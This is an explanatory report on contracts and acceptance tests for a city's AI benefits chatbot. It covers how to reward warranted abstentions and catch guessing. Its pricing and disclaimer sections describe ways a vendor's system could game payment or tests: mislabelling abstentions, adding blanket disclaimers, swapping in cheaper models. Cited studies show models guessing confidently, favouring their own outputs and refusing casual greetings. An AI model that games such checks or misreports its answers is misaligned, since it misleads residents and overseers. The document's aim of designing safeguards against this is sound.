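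The paper calculates contracts for three sizes of the Llama 2 and CodeLlama models, which are now old. Not knowing the vendor's costs raised the buyer's payment by 14.9% on the easier problems and 14.7% on the harder ones. It also raised the lowest expected payment by 15% on a conversation test in which another model scored responses from 1 to 10. The contracts that limited the maximum payment paid nothing for the lowest score, a base payment for most scores and a bonus for the highest.

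*Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) extends this work to services that the buyer can leave at any time. At each step, the vendor uses either the promised model or a cheaper one, and the buyer sees only the quality of the result. The vendor doesn't know when the buyer will stop, so the contract must make the promised model at least as profitable as the cheaper one under any stopping rule. The analysis assumes that the buyer has enough bargaining power to set the terms and leaves out competition between vendors.

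Paying per success doesn't meet this requirement. If the buyer leaves after the first success, the vendor collects one payment whichever model it used, so it prefers the model that costs less per success. On a 50-task software benchmark, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded 1.22 times as often as Claude 3.7 Sonnet (61% against 50%) but cost 3.36 times as much. A higher payment per success wouldn't help, because the vendor would receive it with either model. This is more of a problem for someone who wants one hard task done than for a city whose residents keep asking questions.

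Among the contracts that work, the one with the lowest maximum payment pays a fixed sum if the record of successes and failures is at least as likely to have come from the promised model as from the cheaper one, and nothing otherwise. For the two Claude models, the vendor must succeed on about 56% of tasks to be paid, roughly midway between the models' success rates. An honest vendor could miss that cutoff through bad luck, so the buyer can lower it, but the contract then needs a larger payment. In another calculation, a contract designed to stop a vendor from replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet also deterred it from using any other Claude model on the leaderboard.

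Neither paper models a system that can abstain on individual questions. In Saig and colleagues' model, the vendor can turn down the whole contract, but every prompt gets a response and a score. Velasevic and colleagues' theory allows any quality signal, so a buyer could add "abstained" to "pass" and "fail". But their experiments use only those two results, and an abstention would presumably count as a fail.

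Adding the third result might not protect abstention either. The contract is meant to detect whether the vendor has substituted a cheaper model, so it rewards whatever the promised model does more often than the cheaper one. If the cheaper model abstained more, each abstention would count against the vendor, even if it was warranted.

Both papers also assume that the vendor never pays the buyer. The lowest possible payment for a wrong answer is therefore zero, so a buyer who wants the vendor to earn more from an abstention than from a wrong answer has to pay for abstentions.

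### What the two vendors would earn

The next table applies several pricing schemes to the 1,000 questions in the benefits example. The third column of figures shows what Vendor B would earn if it switched off abstention and got 10 of the extra 280 answers right, as in the earlier calculation. The last column is for a system that declines every question. For the resolution price, the table assumes that every right answer counts as resolved and that half the residents who get a wrong answer leave without objecting.

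| Price terms | Vendor A | Vendor B | Vendor B, guessing | Declines everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 per answer | $1,000 | $720 | $1,000 | $0 |
| $1 per resolution | $840 | $680 | $825 | $0 |
| $1 per right answer, minus $1 per wrong one | $360 | $560 | $300 | $0 |
| The same, plus $0.50 per warranted abstention, checked by the buyer | $360 | $650 | $300 | $100 |
| The same, plus $0.50 per abstention that the vendor labels as warranted | $360 | $700 | $300 | $500 |
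| $800 flat fee, minus $1 per wrong answer and $0.50 per over-abstention | $480 | $670 | $450 | $400 |

Under the resolution price, Vendor B earns $145 more by guessing, even though 270 of its 280 extra answers are wrong. With the error penalty, Vendor B loses $260 by guessing and earns $200 more than Vendor A.

A fee for warranted abstentions increases Vendor B's lead, but the vendor can exploit it if it decides which abstentions were warranted. It could claim the fee for all 280, including the 100 questions that the system should have answered. It would also have a reason to abstain more, because answering a question with a 70% chance of being right earns an expected $0.40, while declining earns $0.50. With the fee available on every abstention, answering earns more than declining only when the chance of being right exceeds 75%, compared with 50% without the fee.

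Checking each label doesn't fully solve the problem, because the vendor may control what information the system has. If the vendor lets the system's copy of the benefits rules go out of date, the system can no longer answer some questions reliably, and abstaining on them becomes warranted. A vendor could also charge twice for the same case by having the system ask for a missing detail, claiming the fee, and then charging again when the system answers. Fin avoids this by charging at most once per conversation.

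Under the flat fee in the last row, the city pays $800 for the 1,000 questions and deducts only for mistakes, so a right answer and a warranted abstention earn the vendor the same amount. The vendor gains nothing by relabelling a right answer or inviting unanswerable questions. If it knows a question is answerable, it should answer when its chance of being right is above 50%, because the expected loss from risking a $1 deduction for a wrong answer is then less than the certain $0.50 deduction for abstaining.

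The deductions are essential because, as Velasevic and colleagues show, the cheaper model is always more profitable if payment depends only on time. With the deductions, Vendor B earns $190 more than Vendor A, so its approach is worthwhile if its system costs less than $190 extra to run. But a vendor whose system declined everything would still collect $400 while spending almost nothing, so the city would also need a minimum for coverage or a right to end the contract.

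To save work, the city could have its staff grade 100 randomly chosen cases and multiply the deductions by ten. They should find about 32 wrong answers from Vendor A, and about 8 wrong answers and 10 over-abstentions from Vendor B. Chance would typically move Vendor B's payment by about $30 in either direction, or about $95 if the staff graded only 10 cases and multiplied by 100. A smaller audit is cheaper for the city, but the vendor may ask for a higher fee because its payment is less predictable.

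*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off for buyers that inspect only some of the work closely. In theory, a buyer could cut its inspection costs almost to zero by inspecting ever more rarely and paying ever more for the work it does inspect. The researchers consider this impractical. One of their remedies is a rule that inspection can only lower the payment, as in the city's audit, and they prove that a best contract then exists.

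A buyer can also use a cheap first check to decide which responses to inspect, but some checks can penalise an honest "I don't know". Saig and colleagues tested response length as the first check, using 805 prompts and three older OpenAI models. Under the best contract, the buyer inspected responses of up to 250 characters and paid $0.47 for each one judged better than a reference answer. Longer responses earned $0.03 without inspection. This contract was worth 14% more to the buyer than the best one without selective inspection. Under such a contract, a short "I don't know" would probably lose to the reference answer and earn nothing, while a long wrong answer would earn $0.03.

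## How can a contract define a warranted abstention and set targets for it?

Under the flat fee in the pricing example, the city deducts money for an over-abstention but not for a warranted one. To apply this rule, the city and the vendor need a definition that lets an assessor tell the two apart. The definition must specify which information the system should use and which problems with a question or its sources justify declining to answer.

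### The information the system should use

Whether a question has an answer often depends on which documents the system is allowed to search. *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Peng, Choubey and colleagues, 2024) defines unanswerable requests relative to the collection of documents that a system searches. A contract can do the same by listing the documents.

The list should refer to the current version of each document, so that a vendor can't justify an abstention by pointing to an outdated copy. *AbstentionBench* treats questions about events after a model's training as a reason to abstain, which is fair for a general-purpose model but not for a product whose vendor has agreed to keep the sources up to date.

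A failed search shouldn't excuse an abstention either. Systems of this kind usually retrieve a few passages and write an answer from them. If the search misses the right page, the model may be right to decline, but the city still isn't getting an answer that is in the documents it supplied. Even researchers can mistake a failed search for a missing answer. Peng and colleagues confirm that a question has no answer in a collection by retrieving the six most relevant passages and checking whether a model can answer from those, so a poor search could make an answerable question look unanswerable. An assessor should check the documents themselves rather than rely on retrieved passages.

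What the user has typed also counts as available information. If a resident has already stated their savings, the system has no good reason to ask again.

### Grounds for abstaining

Researchers have drawn up several lists of situations that call for abstention. Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, started with questions that models could answer and altered the wording or the source text to introduce a defect, such as an ambiguity, a contradiction or a missing fact. Peng and colleagues add requests in a format that the system can't handle. For the benefits assistant, five grounds cover most cases:

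| Ground | Example | A useful response |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | A resident asks whether they qualify but doesn't mention their savings | Ask for the amount |
| Contradictory sources | Two city pages give different income limits | Point out the conflict and pass the case to the office that sets the limit |
| Outside the agreed scope | A resident asks about federal income tax | Name the agency that can help |
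| Ambiguous request | "Can I claim for my partner?" could mean adding a partner to a claim or applying on their behalf | Ask which one the resident means |
| Unreadable input | A photo of a payslip is too blurred to read | Ask for a clearer photo or for the figures |

A defect should justify abstention only if it affects the answer. Muhamed and colleagues built this into their test by giving each type of defect three levels of severity. At the lowest level, a competent system should resolve the uncertainty and answer, so declining is a mistake. For example, if two pages give different income limits but the resident earns less than either, the conflict doesn't affect the answer.

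Both research teams also include questions with a false premise, but a contract can leave these out when the sources supply the correction. For example, if a resident asks how to renew a benefit the city has abolished, the system can answer that the benefit no longer exists.

Peng and colleagues' list also contains requests that raise safety concerns. A contract should count refusals of these requests as policy refusals. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, argues that including safety refusals in an abstention score would distort the measurement of what a system can do. The distinction also has legal consequences. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the US federal government, has drafted *Proposed Government AI System Terms and Conditions* that would forbid a system to refuse because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". Under such a rule, a vendor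 would want the contract to make clear that an abstention for lack of information is not a policy refusal.

### What the response must contain

A bare "I can't help with that" leaves the resident no better off. The contract can require the system to give the reason for each abstention, identify what is missing and direct the user to a next step.

The details of the definition depend on the ground for abstaining, and vague drafting can cause disputes. Peng and colleagues' written criteria accept a plain refusal when a question leaves out essential information. But their instructions to the language model that applies those criteria include an example in which "I don't know" is an unacceptable response to "Who was the Prime Minister in 1956?", because the system should have asked which country the user meant. The stricter rule, which requires the system to ask for a missing fact if the user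 can supply it, suits a contract better.

The reason given for abstaining should also be correct, because a resident who gets the wrong one may go to the wrong office. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) measures this separately from the abstention rate. Muhamed and colleagues found that recognizing when to decline and identifying why are separate skills. In their single-document test, GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the cases it should have declined, but it declined more than 60% of answerable questions and identified the right type of defect only 54.1% of the time.

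The best model on that test, Claude Sonnet 4, declined for the right reason in 73.0% of the cases where it should have declined. With several documents to work from, it did so in only 36.1%, and the best result for any model was 47.4%. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the levels may be out of date. But a buyer whose system draws on many documents should still test separately whether it declines for the right reason, and set a target for that only after a trial.

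The buyer should decide where declined cases go. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (2026) recommends that systems report uncertainty as a separate outcome, so that the organisation using the system can send uncertain cases to manual review, request evidence, escalate them or reject them by default. Any change in how the organisation handles these cases is then a documented policy change, when it might otherwise be a hidden change to the model. A benefits office should rule out rejection by default, since that would deny people benefits because the system lacked information.

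### Why a single target fails

With these definitions, the city can set targets. It needs more than one, because a vendor can meet a cap on errors by answering almost nothing, and can meet a minimum for coverage by guessing.

In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) describe the relationship between the two measures as a risk-coverage trade-off. Risk is the average loss on the inputs a system accepts, which here is the error rate among answers. The idea builds on Chow's 1970 analysis of the trade-off between errors and rejections in pattern recognition.

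Suppose Vendor B's system attaches a confidence score to every response, and the city sorts the 1,000 trial questions from the most confident to the least. The system gets 392 of the first 400 right, 180 of the next 200, 68 of the next 120 and 10 of the last 280. The city can then see what would happen if the system stopped answering at different points:

| Questions answered | Coverage | Wrong answers | Error rate among answers |
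|---|---|---|---|
| The most confident 400 | 40% | 8 | 2.0% |
| The most confident 600 | 60% | 28 | 4.7% |
| The most confident 720 (Vendor B's current setting) | 72% | 80 | 11.1% |
| All 1,000 | 100% | 350 | 35.0% |

These are four points on the product's risk-coverage curve. They show which pairs of targets the product can meet. Vendor B could accept a 5% cap on errors with a minimum coverage of 60%, but not if the minimum were 70%. If the city wants the second pair, it needs a better product.

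In research on such systems, developers typically fix one measure and optimise the other. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), for example, the user sets a limit on errors, and the best solution is the one with the highest coverage within that limit. A vendor may have no reason to maximise coverage, particularly if each answer costs it money, so a contract needs to set numerical targets for both measures.

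The minimum for coverage can force a vendor to guess when the share of unanswerable questions rises. Suppose new rules raise that share from 20% to 45%. Only 550 of every 1,000 questions now have answers, so a vendor that must answer 60% has to guess on at least 50. A cap on the over-abstention rate avoids this because it applies only to answerable questions. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) includes a similar measure, the abstain false positive rate, to detect unnecessary expressions of uncertainty that may confuse users.

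The caps on errors and over-abstention stop a vendor's system from declining every question, and they usually stop it from guessing too. But they can miss guessing when unanswerable questions are rare. If only 20 of 1,000 questions are unanswerable, a system could answer all 1,000, get 950 right and meet a 5% cap on errors with no over-abstentions, even though it made up answers to all 20. The city therefore needs a third target, a minimum warranted abstention rate, to catch this.

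Proving that a system meets several targets at once is harder than proving that it meets one. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) proposes a statistical method for proving several at once and notes that earlier methods controlled errors for a single target chosen in advance.

### From costs to targets

The error penalty gave a threshold for answering in points. The city can calculate one in dollars from what each outcome costs. Let W be the cost of a wrong answer, H the cost of a hand-off and D the cost to the resident of waiting for staff. Answering then costs (1 − p)W on average, and abstaining costs H + D if staff give the right answer, so the system should answer only when

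p > 1 − (H + D)/W.

This is Chow's rule. The table applies it to three classes of question, using made-up costs.

| Class of question | Wrong answer (W) | Hand-off (H) | Delay (D) | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office hours and forms | $20 | $6 | $1 | 65% |
| Eligibility and amounts | $120 | $12 | $6 | 85% |
| Appeal deadlines | $1,000 | $12 | $38 | 95% |

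A wrong answer about an appeal deadline could make a resident lose the right to appeal, so the system needs to be much surer of it than of the office's opening hours. The city can also make the system more cautious when hand-offs to staff are faster, because waiting then costs less. If staff called back the same day and cut the cost of waiting from $38 to $8, the threshold for appeal deadlines would rise to 98%.

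Errors in the confidence scores, like different costs, are a reason to set thresholds by class. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* reports that Chow's single threshold is not optimal when a system's probability estimates contain errors, and that separate thresholds for each class give a better trade-off. The paper tested this on remote-sensing images, so it supports the approach for text only by analogy.

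The city shouldn't copy these thresholds straight into the contract as error rates. An 85% threshold would become a 15% cap on errors, which Vendor B's current setting meets with an error rate of 11.1%, even though only 57% of its 120 least confident answers were right. If all 1,000 trial questions concerned eligibility, those 120 answers would include 52 errors, costing $6,240, while handing the same questions to staff would cost $2,160.

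A better method is to apply the threshold to the trial results. At 85%, the system should answer the first 600 questions and decline the other 400. Errors and abstentions then cost $10,560 in total, compared with $14,640 at the current setting, $11,760 if the system answers only 400 questions and $42,000 if it answers everything. The error rate at the cheapest setting is 4.7%, so the city might set the cap at 6% to allow for chance.

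If the 120 include all 20 unanswerable questions that Vendor B had answered, the new setting declines all 200 unanswerable questions and 200 of the 800 answerable ones, which raises the over-abstention rate from 12.5% to 25%. The city would prefer a product that could answer those questions, but with this product it saves money by sending them to staff. It could cap over-abstention at 28% and require a warranted abstention rate of at least 90%. Vendor B would meet all three targets at the new setting and fail at every other setting in the table.

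Many buyers will struggle to put a price on a wrong answer. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) acknowledge this difficulty in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, noting that it arises, for example, when errors and abstentions have costs in different units. They prove that minimising total cost, maximising coverage under a cap on errors, and minimising errors with a minimum for coverage all lead to the same kind of strategy. In each case, the system should answer when its expected error is below a threshold and decline when it is above.

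A buyer can therefore start with a target and work out what it implies about costs. Choosing 60% coverage for Vendor B means accepting answers that are 90% likely to be right and declining those that are 57% likely to be right. This makes sense only if a wrong answer costs between about 2.3 and 10 times as much as an abstention. City officials may find it easier to judge whether that range is plausible than to name a dollar figure.

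The contract should bind the vendor to measured results, because telling a model the penalty for errors may not be enough to make it abstain reliably. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 leading models on mathematics, medical and science questions, with stated penalties for errors ranging from 1 to 100. The penalties rarely led the models to abstain reliably, and some, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, abstained at about the same rate whatever the penalty. These models are more than a year old, but the newer ones in the *Nature* experiment also answered too often at high penalties.

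### An illustrative clause

The following wording is the author's illustration for the benefits example and does not come from any contract.

> 1. **Agreed Sources** are the current versions of the documents in Schedule 1 and everything the user has entered in the conversation.
> 2. An **Abstention** is a response that gives no answer to the user's question. Technical failures and refusals under usage rules are not Abstentions, and the Supplier must report them separately.
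> 3. An Abstention is **Warranted** if (a) the Agreed Sources lack a fact on which the answer depends; (b) they conflict in a way that affects the answer; (c) the question falls outside the scope in Schedule 2; (d) the question has more than one reasonable meaning, with different answers; (e) the user's input is illegible or in a format that Schedule 2 excludes; or (f) the Reviewer accepts another reason. Any other Abstention is an **Over-Abstention**.
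> 4. In each Abstention, the System must give the correct reason. It must also ask for any missing information that the user can supply or, if there is none, direct the user to a contact in Schedule 3.
> 5. Each quarter, the System must meet all three limits in Schedule 4 for each class of question: a maximum error rate among answers, a maximum over-abstention rate and a minimum warranted abstention rate.
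> 6. An answer with a caveat counts as an answer.
> 7. The Buyer's assessor classifies a random sample of responses. If the Supplier objects within ten working days, an independent Reviewer decides.

The phrase "current versions" in paragraph 1 makes the vendor responsible for stale copies, and the reference to documents rather than retrieved passages makes it responsible for failed searches. The separate report in paragraph 2 discourages a vendor from reporting over-abstentions as policy refusals, because the city would notice a sudden rise in refusals and could ask to see the rule behind them.

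In paragraph 3, the phrases "on which the answer depends" and "affects the answer" exclude trivial gaps and conflicts. Ground (e) stops the vendor from declining legible photos if it has sold the system as able to read them. Ground (f) leaves new grounds to the reviewer, because no list will be complete. AbstentionBench describes its own six scenarios as neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. An open-ended phrase such as "or any other good reason" would let the vendor excuse almost anything. Overlaps between grounds don't matter, because one ground is enough.

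Paragraph 4 treats the quality of an abstention separately from whether it was warranted. If a resident hasn't said how much they have in savings and the system declines to answer without asking, the abstention is warranted but breaches paragraph 4. Paragraph 5 applies the limits to each class separately so that the vendor can't offset bad advice on appeals with thousands of correct answers about opening hours. If a rare class produces too few cases in a quarter for a reliable result, the city could use a longer period.

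### Blanket disclaimers

Without paragraph 6, a vendor could add "This information may be inaccurate" to every response, then count correct responses as answers and use the disclaimer to count incorrect ones as abstentions.

Some research definitions leave room for this. AbstentionBench counts a response that communicates "uncertainty or caveats" as an abstention if it avoids a direct answer. Peng and colleagues classify a single answer without disclaimers as an unacceptable response to an underspecified question, so a vendor could argue that adding a disclaimer makes the same answer acceptable. Ai2's *Broadening the Scope of Noncompliance* also lists disclaimers among the expected responses to some kinds of request. Researchers wrote these definitions to study models and didn't have to account for a vendor with money at stake.

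An assessor can delete any wording that appears regardless of the question and classify what remains. "You qualify. This information may be inaccurate" becomes "You qualify", which is an answer. "You qualify if your savings are below the limit. How much do you have?" is an abstention, because it leaves the decision open and asks for the fact that would settle it. Ravikumar leaves open how to score partial answers, so the parties should agree on a few such examples and attach them to the contract.

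### Who decides disputed cases

Even people who wrote the criteria don't always agree on how to classify a response. Three members of Peng's team independently labelled 150 responses. Their agreement rate was 0.76 on whether a response was an answer, a refusal or a request for clarification, and 0.83 on whether it was acceptable.

A language model can label many more responses, but not accurately enough to settle a payment. Three models matched the researchers' judgement of acceptability 81% to 84% of the time. The judge in AbstentionBench, a small model from 2024, was 88% accurate at recognising abstentions. At that rate, it would misclassify about 120 of the city's 1,000 responses, which is more than the 100 over-abstentions the city found in Vendor B's trial. Newer models may do better, but the city should check any automated judge against its own staff's labels before relying on it.

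The vendor's own model is a particularly poor choice. Muhamed and colleagues had four models create test questions and check both their own and each other's. On the single-document test, the models approved an average of 91.0% of their own questions and 82.1% of those from other models. One of the four approved its own questions less often than the others', so a buyer can't know in advance which way a model's bias will run.

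Under the illustrative clause, the buyer decides first because it knows its own rules. An independent reviewer, such as a benefits adviser from another city or a retired caseworker, makes the final decision because the buyer saves money by finding errors. The parties can add each ruling to the list of examples attached to the contract, which should make later disputes rarer.

### Existing proposals

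Some purchasing requirements already come close to this. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) sets requirements for pre-approving AI chatbots sold to small and medium-sized businesses. IMDA's *Chatbots for Customer Engagement* requires a chatbot to let the business set criteria to "automatically escalate certain type(s) of customer enquiries to human agents" and restrict responses to information on its own website. The vendor must also brief each client before the purchase on risks such as inaccuracy and ways to reduce them.

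These requirements concern features, so a product could pass if the business can send all complaints to staff, even if the chatbot guesses whenever it lacks an answer on another subject. The business also doesn't have to use either feature. Automatic source citation and testing with Project Moonshot, a Singaporean evaluation toolkit, are preferred but not required. Vendors that report a Moonshot test must include BBQ, a social bias benchmark that AbstentionBench also uses because some of BBQ's questions call for abstention. This check is narrow and doesn't involve the business's own documents.

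Other proposals are more general. Mondaq's *Procuring Trust*, which gives advice on UK public contracts, recommends defining how to test accuracy in the buyer's use case, agreeing on what the supplier will measure and report, and clarifying what happens when an output needs review. *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (2026) proposes a taxonomy of requirements that public buyers can write into a tender and verify. It argues that treating interaction with AI as a usability matter is inadequate because AI systems behave probabilistically.

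The most specific proposal is for benchmarks. Ravikumar wants them to score right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, publish abstention rates, break results down by capability and report how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A buyer could ask bidders for the same figures. But the reform targets the rankings that influence which models developers release, and would not settle how much caution a particular legal or medical product needs.

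Neither IMDA nor Ravikumar sets a numerical minimum for warranted abstention. A buyer that wants one will probably have to work it out from its own costs and a trial, as in the benefits example.

### Can a buyer define unanswerable questions in advance?

The contract only has to define the grounds for a warranted abstention, so the parties can write it even though nobody can predict every unanswerable question. An assessor can apply those grounds after a question arrives, just as a court applies "reasonable care" to accidents that nobody foresaw.

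Some evidence suggests that people can apply such categories consistently. Peng and colleagues generated unanswerable questions automatically from two collections of documents. Three members of the team checked 100 from each and judged that 92% fitted the intended category, with agreement rates of 0.85 and 0.88. An expert who checked Muhamed and colleagues' test cases approved 93.1% of the single-document cases and 88.3% of the multi-document ones. In both projects, the questions had been written to fit a category. Residents' questions will be messier, so a city should expect more disagreement.

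That disagreement limits how precise a target can be. If assessors mislabel 16 of the city's 200 unanswerable questions (8%), a vendor could miss a 98% minimum for warranted abstention without making any mistakes. A 90% minimum leaves room for such errors.

### Do users prefer a system that always answers?

A vendor may also reasonably argue that abstentions annoy users. A system as cautious as GPT-4o was in Muhamed and colleagues' test would be of little use. The cap on over-abstention addresses this by making too many needless refusals a breach of contract.

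The argument is weaker for warranted abstentions because users often rate an answer before they can tell whether it is right. The city also pays for some of the consequences of wrong answers, such as appeals and recovering overpayments, so user preference can't be the only consideration.

The vendor can still make abstentions less frustrating. The system could quote the relevant rule without applying it, ask one precise question, or book a call with a caseworker and pass on what the resident has already typed. If the vendor thinks users will still dislike these abstentions, it can use the trial to compare residents' satisfaction after a useful hand-off with their satisfaction after they learn that an answer was wrong.

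## How can an acceptance test catch a system that guesses?

An acceptance test catches guessing only if it contains questions that the system should decline. On the 800 answerable questions in the benefits example, Vendor A gets 85% right and Vendor B 80%, so a test of those questions alone would favour Vendor A, which guesses. Including the other 200 questions, which are unanswerable, reverses the result. The city therefore needs good unanswerable questions, and enough of them that a system is unlikely to pass by luck.

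### Do more capable models make the test unnecessary?

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues at Meta built *AbstentionBench* from 20 datasets with more than 35,000 prompts, including medical questions that omit the patient's details and questions based on false premises. They tested 20 models, including five reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. The researchers compared two of the reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were built on.

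| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill, built on it | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 32B, built on it | 80% | 43% |

Reasoning training raised accuracy slightly and cut abstention by an average of 24 percentage points. Letting s1.1 reason for longer generally made it more accurate and less likely to abstain, although results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. The researchers suspect that training rewards models for definite answers.

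These models are old, but later tests gave similar results. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and ordinary versions of six open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The reasoning versions were again worse at abstaining relative to answering, even though the prompt warned them that information might be missing. They also abstained less reliably than the 83 people in the analysis. The models typically identified the gap within the first quarter of their reasoning, then kept reasoning. Further training that penalised this extra reasoning improved abstention by 14.7% on average, so the weakness is not inherent in reasoning. However, the training and test questions came from the same two benchmarks, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere.

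*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested whether models would decline unsuitable instructions to a robot. No model in the main comparison abstained on more than 39% of the 6,069 tasks. Higher reasoning settings made OpenAI's GPT 5.4 abstain less.

So the finding still holds for these open models and for GPT 5.4 on robot instructions. None of these studies tested the models that led the AA-Omniscience ranking in October 2026, some of which rarely give a wrong answer when they can't give the right one. Buyers should therefore test a product at the reasoning setting they will use.

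### Writing the questions

The city should start with questions that residents have asked, drawn at random from call logs and emails, with personal details removed. A random draw may contain few questions about appeal deadlines, where errors do the most harm, so the city can add more. It then has to weight the results to match the usual mix of questions. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), an international standard for testing fingerprint, face and similar recognition systems, allows such weighting but requires the tester to report the method.

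The share of unanswerable questions needs the same correction. If half the test questions were unanswerable instead of a fifth, Vendor B's error rate among answers would rise from 11.1% to about 18% without any change in the product.

Next, the city can write unanswerable twins of answerable questions. Suppose a resident writes, "I live alone, earn $900 a month and have $1,500 in savings. Can I get help with my rent?" Without the savings figure, no one can answer the question from the rules. To test how the system handles a contradiction, the city can put two different income limits into a test copy of its documents and ask about an income between them. The city should ask the original question and its twin in separate conversations so that the system can't reuse the missing fact.

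The test's difficulty depends on how much the city removes from each question. AbstentionBench made its twins of mathematics and science questions by deleting everything before the final question, which can leave an obvious gap. One set that Tsvilodub and colleagues used removes a single variable from a school mathematics problem, which is closer to a resident forgetting a detail.

A twin may also turn out to be answerable. AbstentionBench excluded one existing dataset because many of its supposedly unanswerable questions made sense without the missing context. Two caseworkers should therefore try to answer each twin from the documents, and the city should discard any that either can answer.

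The city can also invent a benefit and ask how to claim it. *PhantomBench* (2026) reports that models' behaviour on invented concepts reliably predicts their behaviour on rare real ones. The invented benefit would therefore help the city test whether the system makes up answers about obscure real programmes.

A test can score each question together with its twin. *Dr. No* (2026), a study of models that interpret images, uses a measure called dual accuracy, which gives credit only if the system answers the original correctly and abstains on the twin. A system that always answers scores zero, as does one that always abstains. On 200 pairs, a system that gets 160 originals right and abstains on 180 twins could pass anywhere from 140 to 160 pairs, so the separate rates don't determine the paired score.

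The test should include some messages that need no special knowledge, such as greetings, to reveal a product that has become cautious about everything. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adjusting the internal activity of several models to make them abstain more also made them abstain on 64% to 90% of casual conversation openers. One responded to "Hey man, what's up?" by saying that it had no earlier conversation to go on.

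### Running the test

The city should publish the scoring rule and some worked examples but keep the test questions secret. Vendors can then choose a suitable level of caution, as the models partly did in the open-rubric experiment, without preparing for particular questions. Fingerprint testing offers a precedent for keeping test data secret. *DoD-Provided Dataset #1*, part of a fingerprint test by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses 5,257 images that the Department of Defense collected in its operations and that NIST does not release.

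AbstentionBench has no private questions and warns that scores may rise as developers reuse the data. One family of models it tested had already been trained on examples from the same source as some of the test questions.

A question stops being secret once the vendor's system has processed it, because the vendor may have logged it. It is safer for city staff to submit the questions, through the interface that residents will use, than for the vendor to run the test. The engineering blog tianpan.co suggests giving vendors a sealed set of tasks to run themselves under documented conditions, but a vendor could then look at the questions first or report only its best run.

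The test should cover the whole configured product, including its instructions, documents, search settings and confidence threshold. Results for the underlying model can't replace this test. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone and inside systems of several cooperating agents, and the same model scored differently depending on the arrangement. AbstentionBench found that a system prompt describing when to abstain could increase abstention, so a vendor can change the result without changing the model. The city should record the configuration it tested and accept only that one.

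The acceptance test should also ask each question more than once. The MyCity chatbot replied that it had no information about restaurant trash, then gave a detailed answer when asked again in the same words. The tianpan.co post recommends at least three runs and reporting the average and the spread. This is one practitioner's advice, not a tested standard, but one run can miss inconsistent abstention. A system with an independent 90% chance of abstaining on each run will abstain on all three only 73% of the time. The city might require abstention on all three runs for questions about appeal deadlines and use the average for less serious questions.

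### How many questions are enough?

Vendor B abstained on 180 of 200 unanswerable questions, or 90%, but a different 200 might have given a higher or lower rate. The city can allow for this with a one-sided 95% lower confidence bound. This is the lowest true rate at which the system would still have a 5% chance of doing at least this well. A simple approximation, for an observed rate p on n questions, is

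p − 1.645 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

For 180 out of 200, the bound is about 86%, so Vendor B meets an 85% target. For 45 out of 50, the observed rate is also 90%, but the bound is 83% by the approximation and 80% by an exact calculation, so the vendor fails either way. The contract should specify the exact method, known as Clopper–Pearson, because the approximation gives too high a bound for small samples.

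The next table shows how many unanswerable questions a system may answer and still meet the 85% target under the exact method. The last two columns show how often a good system would pass.

| Unanswerable questions | Most it may answer | Chance of passing if its true abstention rate is 90% | Chance of passing if its true abstention rate is 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 25% | 76% |
| 100 | 8 | 32% | 94% |
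| 200 | 21 | 65% | More than 99% |

A small test is therefore unfair to a good vendor. With 50 questions, a system with a true rate of 90% fails three times out of four, although it is better than the contract requires. If the city instead ignores the bound and compares the observed rate with the target, a weak vendor can pass by chance. A system with a true rate of 80% would reach 85% about 19% of the time on 50 questions and 4% of the time on 200.

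The choice also affects the 90% minimum in the earlier example. At its current setting, Vendor B's system scores exactly 90%, but its lower bound of 86% is too low to show that it meets the minimum. At the stricter setting, the system declines all 200 unanswerable questions and its lower bound is 98.5%.

Retests also need a limit, because a system whose true rate is exactly 85% has about a 4% chance of passing the 200-question test on one attempt but about a 19% chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

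The same caution applies to a perfect record. If a system makes an error in 1% of its answers, its chance of giving 300 correct answers in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. So 300 answers without an error support a claim, at 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 1%. They don't support a claim that it is below 0.5%, because a system with a 0.5% error rate would get all 300 right about 22% of the time. The 95% upper bound on the error rate after n answers without an error is about 3/n, so supporting a claim that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 error-free answers.

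Biometric testers call this the Rule of 3. An earlier edition of the biometric standard (BSI, 2006) lists both this rule and a Rule of 30, which says that a test that has produced 30 errors gives 90% confidence that the true error rate is within about 30% of the measured one. At an error rate of 5%, it takes about 600 answers to produce 30 errors.

All these calculations treat the questions as independent. Running 50 questions four times produces 200 responses but still tests only 50 questions. Similarly, 200 twins that all omit a savings figure mainly show how the system handles missing savings figures.

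### Telling an abstention from a hedged guess

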